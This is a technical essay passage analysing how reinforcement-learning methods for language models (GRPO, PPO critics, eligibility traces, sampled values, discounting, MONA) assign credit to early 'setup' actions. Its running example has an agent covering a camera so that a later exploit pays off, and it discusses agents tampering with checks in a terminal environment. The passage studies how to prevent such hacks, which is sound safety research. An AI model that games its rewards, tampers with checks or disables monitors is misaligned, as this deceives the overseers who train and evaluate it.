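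In tasks with several turns and a reward at each, GRPO compares the total reward with an estimate for the first state only. Mishra and colleagues give a correct formula for the resulting error in the advantage and argue that it makes GRPO biased. But the error depends only on what happened before the action, so it doesn't change the average update. The rewards from earlier turns do add noise, as Jang (2026) explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* while correcting an earlier statement about language-model training.

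In the running example, most of that extra noise is in the exploit's credit. REINFORCE can credit the exploit with only the reward at step 10, but GRPO would use the total for the episode, including all eight random rewards. By the two-standard-error test, the learner would then need about 500 episodes to tell that the exploit is better than finishing normally. This is still far fewer than the 9,500 it needs for preparing, but the exploit's lead is smaller than under REINFORCE.

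### When the standard deviation reverses the credit

Pang and Wang's result assumes a large group, in which the standard deviation of the scores hardly varies. In a small group, dividing by the standard deviation can change the sign of the setup's average credit.

In the running example without the random rewards, a group of ten episodes might contain only one that prepares. If that episode finishes normally, it scores 0.9 and the others score 1. The standard deviation is 0.03, so its advantage is −0.09/0.03 = −3. If it uses the exploit instead, it scores 1.9, the standard deviation is 0.27, and its advantage is 0.81/0.27 = +3. GRPO therefore weights a loss of 0.1 as heavily as a gain of 0.9.

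In such groups, preparing breaks even only when the exploit follows it half the time, instead of 10% of the time. At the starting exploit rate of 20%, preparing has an average advantage of −1.8, and its average advantage is also negative in groups where two or three episodes prepare. So GRPO would at first make preparing less likely, even though preparing raises the expected return. With the random rewards included, the standard deviation is around 1.4 in most groups and the effect nearly disappears. A version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, like the one Mishra and colleagues analyse, wouldn't have the problem.

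The division also changes how much each prompt counts. If one response in ten passes, its advantage is +3, compared with +1 for each passing response when half the group passes. A hack that produces the only pass on a difficult prompt therefore gets three times as much credit per response as one that passes on a moderately difficult prompt.

If every response in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Suppose honest attempts at a prompt always fail, and a complete hack, which always passes, occurs in 2% of responses. Then 82% of groups of ten contain no pass. The advantages are also zero when all ten responses pass, so even if some hacked the test and others solved the problem honestly, GRPO gives no credit to either method.

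Pang and Wang drop groups with equal scores, following a popular variant of GRPO called DAPO. They consider this crucial early in training, when the model fails most problems, and late in training, when it solves most of them. Dropping these groups fills each update with groups whose scores differ, so a rare hack has a larger share of the updates, but it can't create a difference where there is none.

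### Longer responses

*DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. This can also reverse the setup's credit. In the group of ten, suppose the setup response that passes has 2,000 tokens, because the model goes on to carry out the exploit, while the one that fails stops after 500. The total credit for a setup token is

$$\frac{0.7}{2000} - \frac{0.3}{500} = 0.00035 - 0.0006 = -0.00025$$

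The setup doubles the pass rate but receives negative credit. DAPO avoids this by dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch. This gives every token equal weight, so the total is again +0.4 before scaling.

Both kinds of division help control noise. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the gradients of individual responses with the average over 128 responses and found that the variance grew roughly in proportion to response length. In Jang's worst case, all the tokens' gradients vary together and the variance grows with the square of the length, because a response of *T* tokens has *T* variance terms and *T*(*T* − 1)/2 covariance terms.

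All tokens share the model's parameters, so a longer response adds more unrelated changes to the update that is supposed to adjust the early tokens that set up the exploit. The score itself doesn't become noisier, because a pass-or-fail score has a variance of at most 0.25 however long the response is.

### How signals cancel between responses

Because of this sharing, a token's probability can fall after a successful response or rise after a failed one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*. They trained three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using batches of 128 problems with 8 responses each, and compared every token's probability before and after an update. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction to the response's advantage. Passing and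 failing responses had similar shares of tokens that became more likely. Most of this mismatch disappeared when the researchers trained only on passing responses.

A first-order approximation shows where the mismatch comes from. If $g_j$ is the gradient of token *j*'s log-probability and $A_j$ is its response's advantage, one update changes that log-probability by about

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\, g_j \cdot g_k\Big)$$

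where η is the learning rate and *N* is the number of tokens in the batch. The first term is the token's own credit, and the second is the spillover from all the others.

Cheng and colleagues estimated the spillover using only the model's last layer. It is strongest between two occurrences of the same token in similar contexts, when the model gave both a low probability. The estimate includes the factor (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *p* and *q* are the two probabilities. This factor is 0.81 if both are 10% and 0.01 if both are 90%. Credit for an unusual setup phrase should therefore spread easily to similar places in other responses, while a phrase the model nearly always writes is hardly affected.

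To test this, the researchers removed selected tokens from the update and checked how another token's probability changed. Randomly chosen tokens raised that probability about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while low-confidence tokens that matched the other token raised it 75% of the time.

When the same phrase appears in passing and failing responses, the opposing signals cancel. A phrase in all ten responses of the example group gets (3 × 0.7) − (7 × 0.3) = 0. A phrase in all three passes and none of the failures gets +2.1. In between, the credit depends on how much more common the phrase is among the passes. The setup appears in one of three passes and one of seven failures, and its average credit per response is

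$$0.3 \times 0.7 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{7}\right) = 0.04$$

which is the covariance from before.

If every response contains the setup but only some go on to use the exploit, the exploit gets credit and the setup gets none. This doesn't hinder the hack, because the model is already writing the setup every time. A phrase that appears only in passing responses gets full credit, even if it has no effect on the test. That credit averages out only over many groups, as the phrase also turns up in failing responses.

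Cheng and colleagues then checked whether the tokens that gained probability made a correct answer more likely. To estimate each sampled token's value, they generated 256 continuations that included it and 256 from the point just before it, and compared how often each set reached the right answer. Tokens that had become more likely had a higher value on average than tokens that had become less likely, in both passing and failing responses. The differences were small, a few thousandths in the chance of success. They grew with more problems per batch and more responses per problem, and shrank or reversed when almost all responses passed or almost all failed. Training on passes alone mainly strengthened formatting and template words, while GRPO shifted the gains towards words that carry the reasoning.

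The value test doesn't show that cancellation is responsible, because Pang and Wang's proof also gives reason to expect higher values among the strengthened tokens. Changing how batches are put together provides better evidence. Training software often splits a group across several updates, so the passing setup response might add 0.7 in one update and the failing one subtract 0.3 in a later update, after the model has changed. Cheng and colleagues kept each group together and balanced the numbers of passes and failures. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 31.9% to 36.1% for the smallest, and from 49.1% to 50.8% for the third. The 7-billion-parameter model's gain is partly due to the ordinary training run collapsing. The last-layer approximation is also fairly rough, matching the full update on a token's direction only about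 70% of the time.

### From final answers to earlier reasoning

A final score can also change a larger early decision, such as which method to use. Pang and Wang trained a Qwen model to find inputs that would make a short program produce a given output, and scored only its answers. On problems like those in training, the model worked backwards through the program in 85% of its responses. On three harder sets of problems, it did so less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole answers by brute force. The researchers could partly predict which method it would use from its internal state before it wrote any reasoning. So the credit reached an early choice, but the learning didn't carry over reliably to new problems. Adding training problems with only one correct answer nearly doubled the use of the better method on the harder sets.

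Drori and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that scoring only a model's final output can also change the reasoning that comes before it.

### Traces without TD errors

Without a critic, there is no TD error for an eligibility trace to pass back. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, substitute the response's advantage for the TD error at every token:

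$$\hat{A}_i \sum_t \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \nabla \log \pi(a_{t-l} \mid s_{t-l})$$

Each token gets credit once for itself and again, with a fading weight, for every token after it. Without discounting or clipping, a token with *n* tokens left, counting itself, has a total weight of

$$1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{n-1} = \frac{1 - \lambda^n}{1 - \lambda}$$

In a ten-step episode with λ = 0.9, the method gives the setup 6.5 times the weight of the exploit. With λ = 0, it is ordinary GRPO, which already uses the full return, unlike TD(0).

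These traces can't locate the step at which success became more likely, because every step has the same advantage. With λ at 0.99, the value that worked best, tokens far from the end get a weight of almost 100, and only the last few hundred get clearly less. A setup and the filler sentence next to it still get nearly identical credit.

Parthasarathi and colleagues nevertheless found that, across four models, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO. Training was less stable, however, so they limited negative advantages to −0.1. Failures then count for much less, which removes most of the cancellation. In the group of ten, with the division by the standard deviation restored, a phrase that appears in every response would get a total of +3.9 instead of zero.

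Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, tested the method without that limit. It did better than GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters but slightly worse on models with 1.7 and 8 billion. The researchers attribute the mixed results partly to clipping, which removes a token's trace credit along with its own gradient.

Their own method, S-trace, passes credit from later tokens that are still within the clipping limit back to an earlier one that has exceeded it. A setup could then keep gaining probability within a batch after ordinary GRPO had stopped raising it. All tokens keep their ordinary GRPO update, but only the 20% where the model was most uncertain receive this extra credit. With λ at 0.9, a selected token can have up to ten times the usual weight, although almost 90% of the extra comes from the next 20 tokens. S-trace would therefore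 strengthen the credit for a setup when the model is uncertain whether to write it. It would do less for a setup with a very low probability, since the model has little uncertainty at that point.

Mou and colleagues measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. S-trace raised this share over GRPO by 1.8 percentage points on the smallest model and 6.2 points on the 4-billion-parameter model, with shorter responses. On the 4-billion-parameter model, choosing the tokens by uncertainty scored 64.7%, compared with 61.1% for choosing them at random. All the tests used maths problems, and none involved a hack.

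He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, redistribute credit without an eligibility trace. They told a model that its finished solution was excellent or terrible, and measured how each statement changed the probability of every token in it. Among tokens that reacted clearly to both statements, more than 90% moved in the same direction for praise and criticism, so the direction is a poor guide to whether a token helped. The largest changes were mostly in replaceable words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". Their method gives such words less credit and other tokens more, without changing the response's total credit or its sign. This improved results on maths problems, but a useful setup in a failed response would still get negative credit, and possibly more of it than under ordinary GRPO.

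## Does a critic make a language model's early credit more accurate?

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, although only a few tokens change the chance of success. PPO trains a critic to estimate that chance after each token, so in principle it can give a setup phrase different credit from the filler around it. At λ = 1, the setting in most of the experiments below, a critic can make early credit less noisy but doesn't change its average. When λ is below 1, it can also change the average, but measurements so far suggest that language-model critics are poor at identifying which step made a difference.

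### A score that fades on the way back

Language-model training inherited its usual setting, λ = 0.95, from work on simulated robots and video games. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, argue that this setting breaks down when a model reasons at length. If the only reward *r* comes at the last token *T*, its direct contribution to the critic's target at token *t* is

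$$\lambda^{T-t}\, r$$

At λ = 0.95, the final score has almost no weight in the critic's target 1,000 tokens earlier. The rest of the target consists of the critic's own estimates, mostly for the next 20 tokens or so. Information about the score therefore moves back about 20 tokens each time the critic fully fits its targets. If the critic stored a separate estimate for every position, that information would take about 250 rounds of fitting to reach a setup 5,000 tokens before the end, compared with one round at λ = 1.

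The delay also brings very little benefit. Bootstrapping helps in the running example because eight random rewards make the full return noisy, but a maths answer gets a single score at the end, so no such noise builds up.

The critic's starting values cause a second problem. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which was trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's estimates therefore rise as the response gets longer, which gives early tokens positive advantages whether or not they helped. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias for a collapse in response length at the start of training. Their method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on responses from a frozen model. It then uses a λ of 1 to train the critic and a lower λ to compute the policy's advantages. With the pretrained critic, the collapse in length disappeared.

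They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the scores were as follows.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0.95 for actor and critic | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, actor λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, actor λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, actor λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, actor λ = 1 | 29.4% |

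At twice that length, VC-PPO reached 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. The paper's introduction reports a jump from 5.6 to 49.0, but that compares runs with different length limits. The experiments don't separate the effects of the two repairs very well. The run labelled as lacking separate λ values has the same AIME score as the run with the actor at 1, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, no run tested a pretrained critic at λ = 0.95.

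The paper also argues that the actor can use any critic without biasing its updates. This is true of the estimate subtracted at a token's own position. But with the actor at 0.95, the estimates for later tokens stay in the sum, as they did for the camera in the second room. Over 1,000 tokens, those estimates have practically all the weight, so a setup that far ahead of the score gets credit only if the critic's estimate changes soon after the model writes the setup.

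VAPO, a later recipe from many of the same researchers, makes the actor's λ depend on the length of the response, because a fixed λ shrinks the last TD error's weight at the first token far more in a long response than in a short one. At λ = 0.99, that weight is 0.37 in a 100-token answer but about 10⁻⁴⁴ in a 10,000-token answer. Keeping it at 0.37 in the longer answer would take a λ of 0.9999. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared VAPO with ordinary PPO at λ = 1 on seven maths benchmarks. VAPO averaged 32.0% against PPO's 34.6% on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 37.6% against 37.5% on an 8-billion-parameter one. VAPO also changes the clipping and adds an imitation term for correct responses, so these scores don't isolate the effect of its λ.

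### What the critic does at λ = 1

Others have found no benefit in a lower λ for the actor. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, searched values from 0.95 to 1 for maths answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and 1 worked best. Without discounting, PPO's advantage is then simply

$$\hat{A}_t = R - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

where *R* is the final score. The critic's later estimates have cancelled, so it can't create false credit for a setup, but it also can't credit a setup before the score arrives.

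Take the group of ten responses from the previous section, where writing the setup raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.5. With an accurate critic, the advantages are:

| | Setup token | Filler token just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Response passes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Response fails | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Average | +0.2 | 0 |

Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO would give the filler +0.7 and −0.3 as well. These average 0.2 whichever filler word the model wrote, so they favour no word over another and only add noise.

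Wang and colleagues point out that the difference between two neighbouring advantages equals the critic's estimate of how much the earlier token changed the chance of success, which is 0.2 here. If the critic gets the direction of that change wrong, the setup gets less credit than the filler in that response. The mistake averages out over many responses because the critic is only a baseline at λ = 1.

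Even a perfect critic does little directly to improve the credit for a setup in the first few words, because its estimate there is just the chance of passing that prompt, which GRPO already estimates from the group's mean score. The critic helps mostly through the later tokens. Once the outcome is nearly certain, an accurate critic gives the remaining tokens advantages close to zero, so they change the shared parameters less. A critic also lets training use one response per prompt, because it replaces the group's mean as the baseline.

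Reducing the noise in the setup's own credit requires a λ below 1, so that the credit comes from the change in the critic's estimate rather than from the final score. But then the critic's estimate has to reflect that the setup mattered.

### Critics that know the problem but not the step

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critics' accuracy by having the model write 256 continuations from each step of a solution and treating the share of correct ones as the step's true value. The critics were well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that their estimates account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9. But for most of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic did about as well as chance at picking the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point in a solution.

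The two findings are compatible. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts these success rates from the prompt alone would have an explained variance of 0.81, even though it couldn't distinguish a setup from any other phrase in the solution.

The critic's errors also grew as solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that it relies on memory for early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalises badly to the more varied later ones. But roughly accurate early estimates do little to help credit a setup action, because its credit depends on a small difference between two estimates.

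Wang and colleagues looked directly at those differences. At five checkpoints in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, they took 512 responses to 64 prompts and sampled 128 continuations at each tenth of a response, from 10% to 90%. They checked whether the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the sampled value. With a standard PPO critic, the directions matched 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. When the model wrongly stated in one response that an equation had only one solution, the chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

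Even a perfect critic would score below 100% on this test, because the sampled values are uncertain, by as much as 0.06 for a difference between two points. But counting only changes larger than their standard error didn't help the standard critic, which scored about 51% with or without that filter in a separate test with a frozen model. The test also measures changes over a tenth of a response rather than over single tokens, and it leaves out the first tenth, where an early setup would be.

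### Adding up the evidence for success

Wang and colleagues' method, TPPO, changes what the critic outputs. When the score is pass or fail, Bayes' rule says exactly how each token changes the log-odds of passing, which is the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{pass})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{fail})}$$

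In the group of ten, the setup appears in one of the three passes and one of the seven failures, so it is 7/3 times as common among the passes. The odds of passing were 3 to 7 before the setup. Multiplying those odds by 7/3 gives even odds, which is the 50% pass rate after the setup.

TPPO's critic therefore outputs one number per token, adds them up, and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function σ:

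$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \le t} f(s_i)\Big)$$

Training compares every estimate with the final result. The number for an early token is part of every later estimate, so training adjusts it whenever one of those estimates is wrong. In a 5,000-token response, the number at token 10 gets feedback from 4,991 positions. Once the critic has learned to add an amount for a setup, that amount stays in the sum unless a later token offsets it, whereas an ordinary critic has to pick out the setup from thousands of tokens each time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the learned numbers are not guaranteed to match the true ratios.

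The improvement in direction was small. With the same frozen model and the same loss function, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 52.7%, or from 51.1% to 53.9% for the clearer changes. In full training runs, TPPO led by 4 to 7 percentage points after the first checkpoint. The benchmark gains were much larger:

| Average on seven maths benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
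| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |

With only one response per prompt, TPPO still averaged 44.9% on the larger model, compared with 37.4% for PPO.

A critic that misjudges the direction almost half the time helps surprisingly much. Wang and colleagues report that the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with a sampled reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's, but we can learn little about the critics from this measure. As long as an estimate lies between 0 and 1, $R - \hat{V}$ is positive after every pass and negative after every failure. TPPO's estimates always lie in that range, so the signs of its advantages can disagree with the reference only where every sampled continuation ended the same way as the response, which makes the reference exactly zero. The PPO-trained model's responses had more of these points. By the last checkpoint, the sampled value changed in only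 49% of its intervals, compared with 68% for TPPO, a 19-point gap that is about as large as the gain in agreement.

A less noisy baseline is a more plausible explanation. On test problems, TPPO's estimates were closer to the sampled values at every position, and its policy gradients were smaller during training. Part of the gain comes from the loss function, since changing only the loss improved ordinary PPO. TPPO's running sum did best with the new loss and deteriorated early with the old one.

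### Sampling continuations instead

VinePPO estimates values without a critic. At every reasoning step, the model writes nine continuations, and their average score is the value at that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. This is one-step bootstrapping with unbiased value estimates, so a step that sets up a later exploit gets credit for the change it caused in the expected score, and the estimate excludes most of the luck in later steps.

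In the example, this method gives the setup's credit a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.5 at λ = 1 with a perfect critic. By the two-standard-error test, it would take about 5 responses containing the setup, instead of 25, to show that its credit is positive.

Generating the continuations made each VinePPO training iteration take up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But PPO needs a second network, which takes 112 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. VinePPO also improved more with each update, and on the same hardware it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. These answers had at most 1,024 tokens. A response twice as long has about twice as many steps, and each continuation is about twice as long, so the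 compute needed for sampling grows roughly with the square of the length.

*ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by measuring only a few points. For each group of eight responses, it selects up to five step boundaries where the model is uncertain about the next few tokens, and samples eight continuations from each. It then averages each measured value with the group's mean score, giving the mean a third of the weight. It uses the results to shift GRPO's credit between parts of a response without changing the average advantage over the response's tokens.

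Suppose the setup is the first 100 tokens of a 2,000-token response, and ProbePO measures a value of exactly 0.5 just after it. Before division by the standard deviation, ProbePO gives the setup's tokens an advantage of 0.29 if the response passes and 0.24 if it fails. GRPO would give them 0.7 and −0.3. ProbePO therefore rewards the setup even if the response later goes wrong, and by a similar amount in both cases.

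ProbePO used at most 2,560 extra continuations per update, compared with an average of 27,265 for VinePPO in the same setting. ProbePO trained in 231 GPU-hours and averaged 19.3% accuracy on six benchmarks, while VinePPO took 944 GPU-hours and averaged 17.3%. Across three models, ProbePO scored 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points higher than GRPO. Hu and colleagues didn't compare ProbePO with a learned critic.

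ProbePO measures where the model is uncertain, so it can miss a rare setup. If the model writes the setup half the time, the uncertainty at that point is 0.69 nats of entropy. If it writes the setup 1% of the time and is otherwise sure what to write, the uncertainty is only 0.06 nats, and ProbePO will probably measure somewhere else. Uncertainty was only loosely related to how much the next token mattered, with a rank correlation of about 0.27, but choosing points at random instead lowered average accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

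### A terminal agent with one attempt per task

All of these tests used single responses to maths problems or similar tasks. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained a 122-billion-parameter model on much longer tasks in a computer's command line. An episode can include more than 300 commands, though the average during training rose only from about 10 turns to 21. Tencent used PPO with γ and λ both set to 1. The model attempts each task once per training step, so there is no group of attempts to compare and the critic is the only baseline.

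An early run rewarded only complete solutions. It raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 43.8% to 47.2%, but never reached the 49.4% achieved by supervised training alone. Its critic started from scratch with an explained variance of −33.6, so subtracting its estimates added far more noise than it removed. Explained variance was negative in 30 of the 58 logged steps.

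The reward in the final run was the number of automatic checks the agent's work passed, divided by 20. The critic had already trained for one pass over another set of tasks, and its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. This model reached 64.0%. Yang and colleagues caution that the two runs also differed in their tasks, their starting model and a technique for keeping training consistent with sampling, so the comparison can't show how much the reward or the critic contributed.

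A smaller experiment on a 27-billion-parameter model isolates the critic better. With a higher learning rate for the critic, its explained variance first became positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the agent's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues conclude that a calibrated critic doesn't guarantee a better policy. If attempts at hard tasks nearly always score zero, a critic can predict those zeros perfectly, but the agent still can't learn anything from them.

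The explained variance in the final run may also be weak evidence of how well the critic judges individual steps. Tasks had a median of 4 checks and a maximum of about 35, and the reward depends on how many pass, so a critic could explain a good part of the variation in reward just by estimating how many checks a task has.

Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO with the same reward and hardware, and it scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the PPO run had reached 56.2% by step 10. They attribute the gap partly to GRPO giving every token the same advantage. But PPO at λ = 1 gives a token the same credit on average as GRPO does. Their other reasons are more convincing for long tasks. A group provides no training signal when all its attempts get the same score, repeated attempts leave room for fewer tasks in each batch, and no group is complete until its slowest attempt finishes.

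### A setup many turns before the score

For an agent like T1, a setup in the third turn gets the same direct share of the final score as an action in the last turn, even if no critic detects the setup. This is useful in long episodes, where the setup can drop out of the text. When the text grows too long, the agent replaces its history with a summary. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, 98.3% of the attempts at a full summary failed, leaving only a short fragment of the history. If the setup is missing from the text, a critic's estimates can't reflect it, and an actor with a low λ would lose the credit in the way described earlier for a hidden camera. T1 gives the final score to every part of the episode, including the parts before a summary.

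An actor can use a lower λ over such distances if it applies λ once per turn instead of once per token. Suppose 10,000 tokens in 18 turns separate the setup from the score. At λ = 0.99 per token, almost none of the last TD error reaches the setup, but at 0.99 per turn, 83% does. Wang and colleagues tried something similar for maths, with one advantage for each segment of a response and λ = 0, and TPPO kept its lead over PPO. But the less weight the final score has, the more the setup's credit depends on the critic's value estimates reflecting the setup, and the measured critics were close to chance even over a tenth of a single response.

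Sampling could also replace the critic for a command-line agent, but it is harder than in maths. To continue a maths solution from the middle, the model needs only the text so far. A command-line agent would also need its files and running programs restored to their earlier state for every continuation.

The remaining difficulty at λ = 1 is noise. Suppose a setup lets the agent pass two extra checks, for a gain of 0.1, and scores on that task otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even with a perfect critic, the two-standard-error test takes 36 episodes that contain the setup. T1 trained for about three passes over 15,000 tasks, so it encountered each task only a few times. A setup that works on only one task would almost never get reliable credit, but one that works in the same way on hundreds of tasks could. Yang and colleagues' checks run inside an environment the agent controls,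 and the only protection against tampering is that the tasks are screened in advance. The agent would therefore be most likely to learn to exploit a weakness that many tasks share.

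## Which settings stop credit from reaching the setup, and which only slow it?

Developers who can't predict which weakness an agent will find could try to make its training short-sighted, so that no early step gets credit for a later exploit. A discount γ or a short horizon changes what training maximises, because the discount shrinks later rewards and the horizon leaves them out. Using one-step TD (λ = 0) changes only how training estimates the return, even though each update looks only one step ahead.

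### Trace, discount and horizon on the running example

If the agent tries the exploit with probability *e* after preparing, the true advantage of preparing over skipping is

$$-0.1 + \gamma^9 e$$

because the exploit's extra reward of 1 arrives nine steps later.

| Setting | Exploit follows 20% of the time | Exploit always follows |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, λ = 1 | +0.10 | +0.90 |
| γ = 1, λ = 0, once the critic is accurate | +0.10 | +0.90 |
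| γ = 0.95 | +0.03 | +0.53 |
| γ = 0.9 | −0.02 | +0.29 |
| γ = 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Horizon of nine rewards | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| γ = 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

As long as the state records the camera, λ = 0 delays the credit but doesn't change which actions eventually receive it. *SeeUPO* (2026) bounds the bias of generalised advantage estimates by the critic's largest error times a factor that ranges from 1 at λ = 1 to 1 + γ at λ = 0. The delay can still prevent a hack if the agent happens to stop preparing before the critic learns the setup's value, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

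A discount lowers the true value of preparing. At a 20% exploit rate, preparing is worthwhile only if γ⁹ is above 0.5, or γ above about 0.926. If the exploit always follows, γ⁹ only has to exceed 0.1, and the threshold for γ falls to about 0.774.

Between those two thresholds, training discourages preparing at first but may later encourage it. The exploit's reward is immediate, so a discount doesn't weaken its credit at step 10, and the exploit rate keeps rising in the episodes where the camera happens to be covered. If training followed its averages exactly, as in the earlier calculation for REINFORCE, then at γ = 0.8 the preparing rate would fall only from 10% to about 7%. By then the exploit rate would have passed 75%, and preparing would start to increase the expected discounted return. So the lower threshold determines whether training eventually favors preparing. *Reducing Blackwell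 and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite decision problem has a threshold of this kind, above which any policy that is optimal with discounting is also optimal in the long run. In the running example it is 0.774.

The threshold also depends on the delay and the size of the extra reward. With γ at 0.99, a setup that reduces immediate reward by 0.1 and leads to an extra reward of 1 is worthwhile if the extra reward arrives within about 229 steps. If the exploit gave an extra reward of 10 instead of 1, the threshold in the ten-step task would fall from 0.774 to 0.60.

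A fixed horizon stops all credit from rewards that fall beyond it. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a return that counts only the next *h* rewards, and learns it with a separate value estimate for each horizon. The estimate for *h* rewards bootstraps from the next state's estimate for *h* − 1, so it never includes later rewards. With a horizon of nine, the exploit's reward never reaches step 1, however large it is. Adding up nine rewards and then bootstrapping from an ordinary critic wouldn't block it, because the critic's estimate can include the exploit's value. The drawback of a fixed horizon is that the designer has to guess how many steps separate the setup from the exploit. If the agent could also cover the camera at step 2, a horizon of nine would credit it there.

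Even with γ = 0, the agent can still learn the exploit itself. By the same averages, the complete hack would at first rise from 2% of episodes to about 3%, because the agent would learn to exploit covered cameras faster than it stopped covering them. If preparing didn't reduce the agent's reward, training would not discourage it, and about 10% of episodes could continue to end in a hack.

### MONA: short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

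An agent that ignores the future can't learn useful preparation either. Farquhar and colleagues try to recover some of it by having an overseer supply the foresight. Their method, MONA, stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It trains each action on

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. To use it with a policy gradient, the developer cuts every episode into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, and trains as usual.

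In the running example, an overseer who sees no use for a covered camera gives no extra approval for preparing, so preparing totals −0.1 and training discourages it. This holds even if the overseer doesn't know about the exploit, as long as preparing gets less than 0.1 more approval than skipping.

The paper states its main guarantee in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on some quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this is the case exactly when a path of arrows runs from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts towards the objective. For an action $a_i$ that leads to a state $s_i$, the theorem gives these control incentives:

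$$\text{MONA: } s_i,\; r_i^I,\; r_i^A \qquad\quad \text{ordinary RL: } s_i, \dots, s_T,\; r_i, \dots, r_T$$

The proof traces the causal paths from an action to later rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to every later reward. Under MONA, the action $a_i$ still affects later states and rewards, but the objective for $a_i$ no longer includes those later rewards.

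MONA still trains the agent on the approval $r_i^A$, so the agent has an incentive to make an action look more useful than it is. MONA also doesn't prevent an exploit that works in a single step. If someone else has covered the camera, trying the exploit at step 10 earns a reward of 2 immediately, and MONA reinforces it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

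The theorem also doesn't rule out hacks that the agent reaches for other reasons. A model may have picked up a habit of gaming tasks from other parts of its training, or a setup may happen to earn immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, so a longer horizon doesn't reliably increase the return.

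The paper also describes a version between MONA and ordinary training, which counts the rewards over several steps and then adds approval for the state reached. This restores some credit for setups within that window, but it also makes an early action's credit depend on later choices that training is still changing. The researchers call the resulting dynamics hard to predict.

### How a step reward can bring the credit back

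Setting γ to zero removes the exploit's credit only if the step reward doesn't already include it. Suppose the overseer measures usefulness by letting a frozen copy of the starting agent finish the episode many times. The copy exploits 20% of the time, so it averages 1.2 from a covered camera and 1.0 from an uncovered one. These averages estimate future return, as a critic does, so preparing scores −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 more than skipping, the same as with full returns.

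Freezing the copy stops the credit from growing as the trained agent learns to exploit. But if the developers occasionally refreshed the copy, the approval would come to reflect a rising exploit rate. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan task, the agent learned to influence a frozen decision-maker through the tone of its summary, so the hack reappeared under MONA.

The paper ranks six ways to construct approval, from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies them to the running example, where preparing is worthwhile if the extra approval is above 0.1.

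| How the overseer decides on approval | Extra approval for covering the camera |
|---|---|
| Considers whether it would help the overseer do the task | 0 |
| Predicts its usefulness to the agent without watching what follows | 0, unless the overseer mistakes the exploit for progress |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | 0.2 if the forecasters expect the exploit |
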